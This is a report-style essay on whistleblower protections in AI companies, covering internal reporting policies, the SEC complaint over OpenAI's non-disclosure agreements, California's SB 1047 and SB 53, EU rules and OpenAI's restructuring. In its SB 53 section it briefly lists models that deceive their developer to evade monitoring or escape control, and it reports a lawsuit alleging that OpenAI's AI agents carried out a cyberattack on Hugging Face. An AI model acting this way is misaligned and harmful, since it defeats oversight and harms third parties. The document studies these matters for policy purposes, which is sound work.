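AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and found that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The remaining problems included the lack of any appeal and doubts about how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives.

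OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously. This may well be true, but nobody outside the company has publicly audited the system, so the claim can't be verified.

### Reporting at the other companies

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but it published one soon afterwards. AIWI notes that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Anthropic has a broader internal policy on other misconduct but has not published it.

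The narrow scope of the published policy matters because Anthropic writes the framework, and when it removes or softens a commitment, it also narrows what employees can report as a breach. The Future of Life Institute criticises the framework's third version for weakening the company's commitment to pause development. An employee who thinks the framework itself has become too weak would need to use the internal policy, which outsiders cannot read.

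Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that employees could report concerns to the board, a dedicated ethics officer, an independent third party or a regulator, and could take a concern to outsiders if the company missed its deadlines. If this description is accurate, the system may be the strongest of the five. But the public can read only Google's code of conduct, in which the company tells employees how to raise concerns and promises not to retaliate.

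Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. The reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk. These people may understand the problem best, but some of them are likely to have made the decision that worries the employee.

In 2025 xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. Reports went to managers, lawyers, human resources or the authorities. The engineer who worried about two days of testing could have used this policy only if the short test broke a law.

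None of the five companies has clearly provided a way to report concerns to an independent organisation with expertise in AI, though Google DeepMind may have one. OpenAI and Anthropic use outside services that pass on reports but do not assess whether a model is dangerous. AIWI has tried to fill this gap with Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

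Talking to outside experts may still be risky for employees. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October for allegedly mishandling information. The researcher says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

### Were internal channels enough?

OpenAI's first reply implied that its hotline and board committee already met the need. Internal reporting is quick and private, and it can reach people who understand the model and have the power to fix it. Employees also tend to prefer it. *Call on AI Companies*, a post for AIWI's 2025 campaign, cites data showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation.

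Internal channels evidently failed those people, but the figure does not measure how often such channels fail. Employees whose managers fixed the problem had no reason to go to the commission, so they do not appear in the data.

AIWI also cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't by itself show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the victims even if the risks are the same. AIWI argues more persuasively that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest, not the employee's, and may later have to defend the company against her.

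An internal channel works best when senior managers don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. The signatories were more worried about executives who knew about a risk and had decided to accept it. A hotline run by those executives' subordinates is unlikely to change their minds, which is why the signatories also wanted access to regulators and independent experts. OpenAI's policy does at least let employees contact the authorities without telling the company first.

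### Can outsiders tell whether the channels work?

The Future of Life Institute has scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10, giving a zero for any item on which it has no information. Its 2026 index uses 29 items drawn from international standards, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether they can appeal. The earlier scores come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and a second analysis it made late that year.

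| Company | July 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For comparison, the institute gave the international standard for whistleblowing systems a score of 8.35 in July 2025. Most of the companies have moved towards that level, but part of the improvement probably comes from better disclosure. Google DeepMind published no new policy, yet its score more than tripled in a few months, most likely because it answered the institute's questions more fully.

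Individual scores can also be wrong. The 2026 index gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy says it can communicate with anonymous reporters through the hotline. The index also gives OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. A gap of a few tenths between two companies' scores therefore means very little.

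The institute's findings about what is missing are more certain. All nine companies in its 2026 index scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work and zero for independent certification. None publishes how many reports it receives, what they concern or what happens next. This information would help outsiders tell whether employees trust and use a hotline. The institute notes that other large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, already publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

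On the five-grade scale, OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels count as written or practical changes. Outsiders have confirmed that the policies exist, but not that the channels protect anyone or lead to better decisions.

### A culture of open criticism

Culture is harder to assess than a contract or a hotline. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI describes raising safety concerns as a core part of its mission. It also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and proper debate, and adds that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. The advice is sensible, but it could discourage a hesitant employee from reporting a real danger.

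In January 2026, the month OpenAI issued that policy, it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That difficulty isn't evidence that OpenAI retaliated, but colleagues who can't tell why she was dismissed may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

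Google also denies retaliating against a DeepMind engineer, who has told a British employment tribunal that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel.

Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began.

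The Future of Life Institute suggests that companies test their culture by surveying staff anonymously and publishing the results, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute reports no such survey for any of the companies it grades. Companies have responded to the demand for open criticism with promises, but without such surveys outsiders have little they can check.

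### Would the last demand license leaks?

Companies have most strongly resisted the demand about confidential information. Transformer describes executives' fear that employees could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing and make the company unmanageable. An engineer with a grievance could call almost any document risk-related, and a rival or hostile government could read whatever she published. If she was mistaken, the company could not undo the damage. OpenAI also argues that its technology affects national security. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

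This objection is strong because the signatories didn't define "adequate" or "failed." An employee could have decided for herself that her company's process was inadequate and gone straight to the press. The signatories expressly protected trade secrets in their demand for open criticism, but in their demand about confidential information they asked only that employees avoid revealing it unnecessarily.

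However, OpenAI already has to accept a similar rule in Europe. An appendix to its policy explains that European Union law may protect someone who goes to the media after reporting a problem and seeing no appropriate action within the legal time limit. The law may also protect her if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. The European rule is narrower than the signatories' demand, because it covers only breaches of EU law and leaves courts to judge whether the employee met the conditions. But it shows that the law can protect disclosure as a last resort without letting employees publish whatever they like.

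Outside Europe, the companies' positions are less clear than their survey answers suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said it fully protects employees who go to outsiders, a category that included accredited journalists, when internal channels fail. It added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Apart from its European appendix, OpenAI's 2026 policy mentions only public authorities, and it lists media leaks of confidential information as an example of misconduct.

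Google DeepMind gave the same answer about outside disclosures, but also said that some of its agreements restrict public disclosures. Its whistleblowing policy may override those agreements when other channels have failed. An employee would need to read the policy to find out, and might still want legal advice before going to the press.

### How much the letter achieved

The letter came too late to have caused OpenAI to set up its hotline or drop most of its non-disparagement clauses. It is more likely to have influenced the publication of OpenAI's first policy on handling internal warnings in October 2024, four months after the letter. The policy gave the public a first look at how an AI company handled such warnings. But the signatories had not specifically asked companies to publish their policies, and OpenAI had also faced new criticism in July 2024 over whether its confidentiality agreements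 deterred people from going to regulators.

The expanded policy of January 2026 has even more possible causes. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the group sent its critique. California had passed a law requiring large AI developers to have anonymous internal channels. Anthropic had just published its own policy, and OpenAI may not have wanted a competitor to look more open. The letter may have influenced some of these events, but OpenAI would probably have had to strengthen its policy even without it.

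AIWI also warns that company policies generally do not give employees rights they can enforce in court. Better drafting may not fix this, and most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at any time. The signatories had asked companies for voluntary commitments, but campaigners increasingly wanted legislation. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues opened their case for a federal law with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit contract and the thirteen signatories' complaint. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

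## From company promises to whistleblower law, July 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2024 some OpenAI insiders also turned to public authorities, which can demand documents, impose fines and change the law.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's contracts illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, and made it public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

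The whistleblowers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule. Because it applies to any "person", it covers private companies such as OpenAI.

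Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements contained violations.
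- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

Someone whose original information leads to a successful SEC case can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise. On a $20 million penalty, that would be $2 million to $6 million. An employee who had signed away the payment could still contact the SEC, but she would have much less reason to risk her career.

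The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, which dealt with only the first of the four allegations. Kohn also pointed out in the letter that in 2015 the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality agreement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording.

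Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No finding or penalty against OpenAI has since become public. Debevoise reported in March 2026 that the SEC had put less emphasis on enforcing the rule under the Trump administration. The SEC still enforced the rule in May 2026, when it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower payments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The Foot Locker case closely resembles the fourth allegation against OpenAI.

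Even a successful complaint would have helped only some of the people the right-to-warn signatories wanted to protect, because the rule protects only reports about securities law. An engineer who thought a model's safety tests were too short would have had to argue, for example, that her company had misled investors about them.

### The senators' questions

On 22 July 2024, four Democratic senators and one independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024). The questions covered OpenAI's treatment of critics, its computing pledge, its defences against theft and its safety testing. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July.

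The table gives Kwon's answers to five of the questions. They come from NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), published extracts from his letter, and a follow-up letter in which two Massachusetts Democrats, Warren and Trahan (2024), quoted him.

| What the senators asked | What OpenAI answered |
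|---|---|
| Will it honour the pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety? | Yes, over several years, counting safety work across the whole company |
| Will it refrain from enforcing non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except for mutual ones |
| Will it give up other ways to penalise critics, such as barring them from tender offers? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and will not do so |
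| How can employees raise safety concerns? | Through an anonymous "Integrity Line" and other means described in the employee handbook, which forbids retaliation and allows reports to any government agency |
| Do independent experts test its systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 outside experts about GPT-4o |

Kwon's answer about tender offers was the weakest. The senators had specifically asked about access to sales, but he replied about cancelling equity, which OpenAI had renounced in May. He could easily have confirmed that current and former employees could sell on equal terms, as the company had reportedly assured them in June.

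Kwon's answer about computing power was more defensible, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had pledged the 20% for controlling superintelligent AI, and Kwon now applied the pledge to "AI safety", a much broader category, so the company could count more of its ordinary work towards it.

Grassley wrote separately on 1 August. His staff had spoken to OpenAI twice in July and requested its employment agreements, but had not received them. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts, the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. A company spokesperson responded that OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees", but Kwon had told the other senators the day before that mutual agreements were an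 exception.

A week later Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished any of the people who made them. OpenAI was still not publishing such figures in 2026.

Warren and Trahan also noted that Microsoft had first denied but later confirmed testing Bing with an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was therefore largely correct.

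The senators' letters could embarrass OpenAI but did not legally require it to produce documents. Their clearest result was a written record of the company's promises. OpenAI also told the senators that in July it had sent current and former employees a second message about the changes and updated the relevant documents. The SEC complaint became public that month and Grassley's staff were asking for the contracts, so outside pressure may well have prompted the second message.

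### SB 1047

In California, insiders could support SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The version of *SB 1047* published by the California Legislature would have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the state's attorney general or labour commissioner. Employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating the bill's requirements or that its model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The second ground would have protected warnings about dangers that were still legal, as the right-to-warn signatories wanted. The National Law Review judged that the bill took "notable steps" towards addressing the signatories' concerns.

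On 9 September, with the bill on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 at publication, of whom 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta). Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the right-to-warn letter three months earlier. The named supporters included Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Anthropic cofounder Chris Olah.

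Employees publicly opposed their own companies' lobbying, which is unusual in any industry. Business groups opposed SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and warned that they would duplicate federal work and stifle innovation.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. The veto also blocked the bill's whistleblower protections.

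### From the veto to SB 53

In the same month, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to study how California should govern advanced AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its section on whistleblowers opens with the right-to-warn letter, then notes that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal. It suggests that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks. The working group took no position on any particular bill and deliberately did not address how such protections should interact with non-disclosure agreements.

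Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names the report among the reasons for the law. It repeats one of the report's principles almost word for word, calling whistleblower protections and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency", but leaves out third-party evaluations, which the report had included in the same sentence.

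SB 53 is mainly a transparency law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Its whistleblower rules were narrowed before it passed. An earlier draft (California Legislature, 2025) protected any employee who reported a critical risk. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrower eligibility and weaker safeguards to late amendments.

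### What SB 53 protects

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers and that only OpenAI counted as large. The list is probably longer now, since the leading companies have trained more powerful models.

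The strongest protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or after a company loses control of one, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The definition might include everyone who works on information security or only a small team that studies catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide.

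A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. One is a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about safety. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

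- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

She doesn't have to be right, but she needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports.

She may take her report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

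Large developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously, and employees need only good faith to use it. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and share reports with its directors and officers at least every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. This partly meets the signatories' demand for an anonymous route to the board. But the law requires no outside check of the anonymity, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who reported.

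If a company punishes a covered employee, she can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. While the case continues, a judge can order a temporary remedy, taking into account whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues. If the company loses, the judge can make it pay her lawyers.

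An employee's lawsuit is a bigger deterrent than the fine. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten and a half minutes. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that failing to comply could cost up to $1 million per violation, but the statute sets that maximum for violations of its transparency rules.

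### Who is left out

Most employees are not protected if they report a danger that breaks no law, but they can still report violations, including violations of SB 53, under California's general whistleblower statute. This is a gain because a company that ignores its published safety framework is now breaking the law, and any employee may report it to the authorities.

Neither protection covers outside evaluators or contractors, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test models. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even in an emergency. It also omits some serious dangers, such as a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, or a risk of 49 deaths.

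Suppose Ana tests models for biological risks at a large developer in San Francisco. She finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with spreading a deadly virus, and her managers decide to release it without safeguards. Ana is almost certainly a covered employee. If she tells the attorney general and the company fires her two weeks later, she can sue, and the timing will help her show that her report contributed to the firing.

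Ben, a researcher at the same company, makes models run faster and has no safety duties. He sees Ana's results and sends the attorney general the same warning. If the release breaks no law, SB 53 does not protect him unless he reasonably believed that the company had skipped safeguards its published framework required, so he would need to read the framework before writing to anyone. Ana would lose her clear protection if she posted her results online instead of writing to the attorney general.

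### Employers' objections

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats companies' concerns about trade secrets as serious, and says someone could use leaked information to undermine safety and security. It also notes that protecting contractors would cost companies more, because the companies might need new reporting channels.

SB 53 addresses the first objection fairly well. It protects reports only if they go to officials or people inside the company, exempts them from California's public records law, and directs the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. As a result, the public may never hear of a well-founded warning.

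The other worry is that an employee who expects to be dismissed could file a weak safety report in bad faith and then call the dismissal retaliation, and the company would face the higher standard of proof. The requirement of reasonable cause should exclude invented claims, and companies may still discipline people for unrelated conduct. But an employer with patchy records of an employee's poor performance might find it safer to keep her. Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one valid concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can create legal risk. It adds that some whistleblowers have valid concerns but lack context about the company's other priorities.

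### Europe and Congress

The European Union's AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products follow the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation, was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026.

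The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, so it would help some people SB 53 leaves out. But a researcher employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it against an American employer.

In the United States, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about violations of federal law or about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive their rights. The bill would protect Ben, as well as a contractor who had run Ana's tests.

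The federal proposals were still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand them. A vote by the end of the year looked unlikely. Stanciuc reported in September that even three other AI bills in the Senate had no timetable (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Congress could also weaken California's law. Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules would depend on the final wording.

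### Use of the laws so far

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 has become widely known. Employees may have sent reports to the attorney general, but these are confidential, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

California's most prominent case against an AI company rests on older laws. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. The front page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. An employee who had foreseen such an attack might have struggled to use SB 53's catastrophic-risk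 protection, because she would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### How much the insiders contributed

The insiders' influence is easiest to trace in the content of SB 53. The right-to-warn signatories complained that existing law protected only reports of illegal acts. The governor's working group cited their letter and repeated the point, and lawmakers then protected some reports of dangers that were not illegal. OpenAI's exit contracts had also shown lawmakers how a company could silence its staff.

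But the idea of protecting whistleblowers was older than the letter. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had proposed it as a remedy for secrecy about algorithms. Wiener introduced SB 1047 four months before the letter, and he had California's general whistleblower statute as a model to extend. Grassley had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade, and Warren and Trahan had sponsored whistleblower bills for other fields. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, so the OpenAI insiders did not prompt it.

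The employees who backed SB 1047 were part of a much larger coalition, but the bill was still vetoed. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists unions, artists, youth groups and 77% of California voters among the bill's supporters, and adds that Anthropic considered it good on balance.

California would probably have passed some whistleblower protection for AI workers without the insiders, since sympathetic lawmakers were already looking for opportunities. Without them, it would have been less likely to protect warnings about dangers that broke no law, because few people outside the companies had reason to notice that gap. The insiders had less influence over who would qualify. The signatories had sought protection for all current and former employees, but the legislature protected only a small group, whose boundaries are still unclear.

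## Former employees and OpenAI's change of corporate structure, 2024 to 2026

While lawmakers debated new protections for whistleblowers, some former OpenAI employees turned to state attorneys general. A charity controlled OpenAI, and attorneys general already had the power to make charities keep to their purpose.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit set up a business in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit kept full control of the business and capped what investors could earn. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

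OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted conventional shares. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank had promised tens of billions of dollars on condition that OpenAI restructure.

*OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (The Decoder, 2024) describes objections that two former employees raised almost at once. Miles Brundage saw "red flags" and worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the public benefit corporation free to become a normal company. Jan Leike wrote that this was not what he had signed up for.

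### The court brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, in which people outside a case offer a court information or arguments, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it money, accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, and four had signed the right-to-warn letter by name. They could speak more freely because OpenAI had released most former staff from non-disparagement obligations the year before.

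Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes the former employees' central claim, that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they also said OpenAI had used that role as a key recruitment tool, especially with candidates who worried about safety. Some had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI honest. If so, the promise OpenAI now wanted to drop had already helped it hire people who would otherwise have worked for its rivals.

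The twelve former employees were particularly concerned about one commitment in the Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles. OpenAI has promised that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The former employees argued that shareholders in control of the company would want it to keep competing, and might cut corners on safety to catch up.

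OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic, where some of the twelve former employees now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. The suggestion of hypocrisy was partly fair, but Anthropic had never been a charity. Todor Markov, one of those who had moved there, told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won (*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025).

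Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether Musk's claims could go forward, which is mostly a question of law, and she found that the facts the former employees offered did not help her answer it. She had accepted earlier briefs from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and from Encode, an advocacy group.

OpenAI still quoted the rejected brief in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to show that the 2019 change of structure had served the mission. It cited the twelve as saying that the 2019 structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". After quoting that line with approval, OpenAI could hardly deny that nonprofit control had helped it recruit.

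### Not For Private Gain

Six days after the brief, a larger group sent Bonta and Jennings an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025). More than 30 people signed it, including law professors, three Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees, five of whom had also joined the brief. One organiser, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created", as Newsday reported. The group later also delivered the letter to OpenAI's board, according to NBC DFW.

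The signatories argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI went well for humanity, and that building it was only one means to that end. They said the nonprofit should not sell its control at any price, because no sum of money would give it as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The attorneys general would also lose power, because they can hold a charity's directors to its mission but have no such authority over the directors of a public benefit corporation.

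OpenAI's best argument was that a safety-minded company cannot influence anything if it runs out of money. It told Bonta that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, while Meta and Google were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. The signatories answered that this assumed humanity would be better off if OpenAI won the race. They doubted this, citing the unkept promise of computing power for safety and the exit contracts, both of which earlier insiders had brought to public attention. They also pointed out that OpenAI could give investors simpler shares without removing the nonprofit's control.

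They asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, halt the planned restructuring, and preserve six safeguards. They also wanted a more independent board with its own staff and budget.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Taylor did not mention former employees, and neither did Altman in a letter to staff published the same day, though "civic leaders" could include some of them. The business would still become a PBC and would remove the caps on investors' profits.

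Altman said the compromise worked well enough for investors to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. He also said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). So the signatories seem to have been right that OpenAI could simplify its shares without ending nonprofit control. This also means OpenAI gave up less in the concession than the December plan had implied.

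It was not yet clear how much OpenAI had conceded. In a second letter, dated 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the announcement a possible step in the right direction but objected that "control" could mean very little. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder can generally elect a company's directors and sometimes remove them, but does not run the company. The PBC's directors would still have to weigh profit against the mission, whoever had appointed them. Only large shareholders could sue over a neglected mission, and there was no reported case of one doing so.

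The group therefore asked for the PBC's founding document to put the mission above all other interests. It also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or an equally strong way to enforce the mission. Three days later, OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors at any time and for any reason. The press had reported the week before that this power was undecided. But OpenAI was replying to a petition from charities and labour leaders, and there is no evidence that the second letter changed its decision.

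### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bonta and Jennings obtained 20 commitments from the company before agreeing not to object. The table compares the results with the main requests in the April letter, using the analysis in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Request in April 2025 | Result in October 2025 |
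|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no |
| The attorneys general can enforce the mission | Only through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 commitments |
| Profits above the caps go to the nonprofit | No, but it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold within 15 years |
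| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist | The PBC adopted the Charter as its principles, but not in its founding document |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No |
| Most directors have no personal stake in the company | Most must be independent, but the PBC's board judges who qualifies |

Under the first of these terms, directors deciding whether to release a dangerous model must not consider what a delay would cost. They may consider money when deciding which laws to lobby for, although lobbying can also affect safety. The commitments also preserve the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

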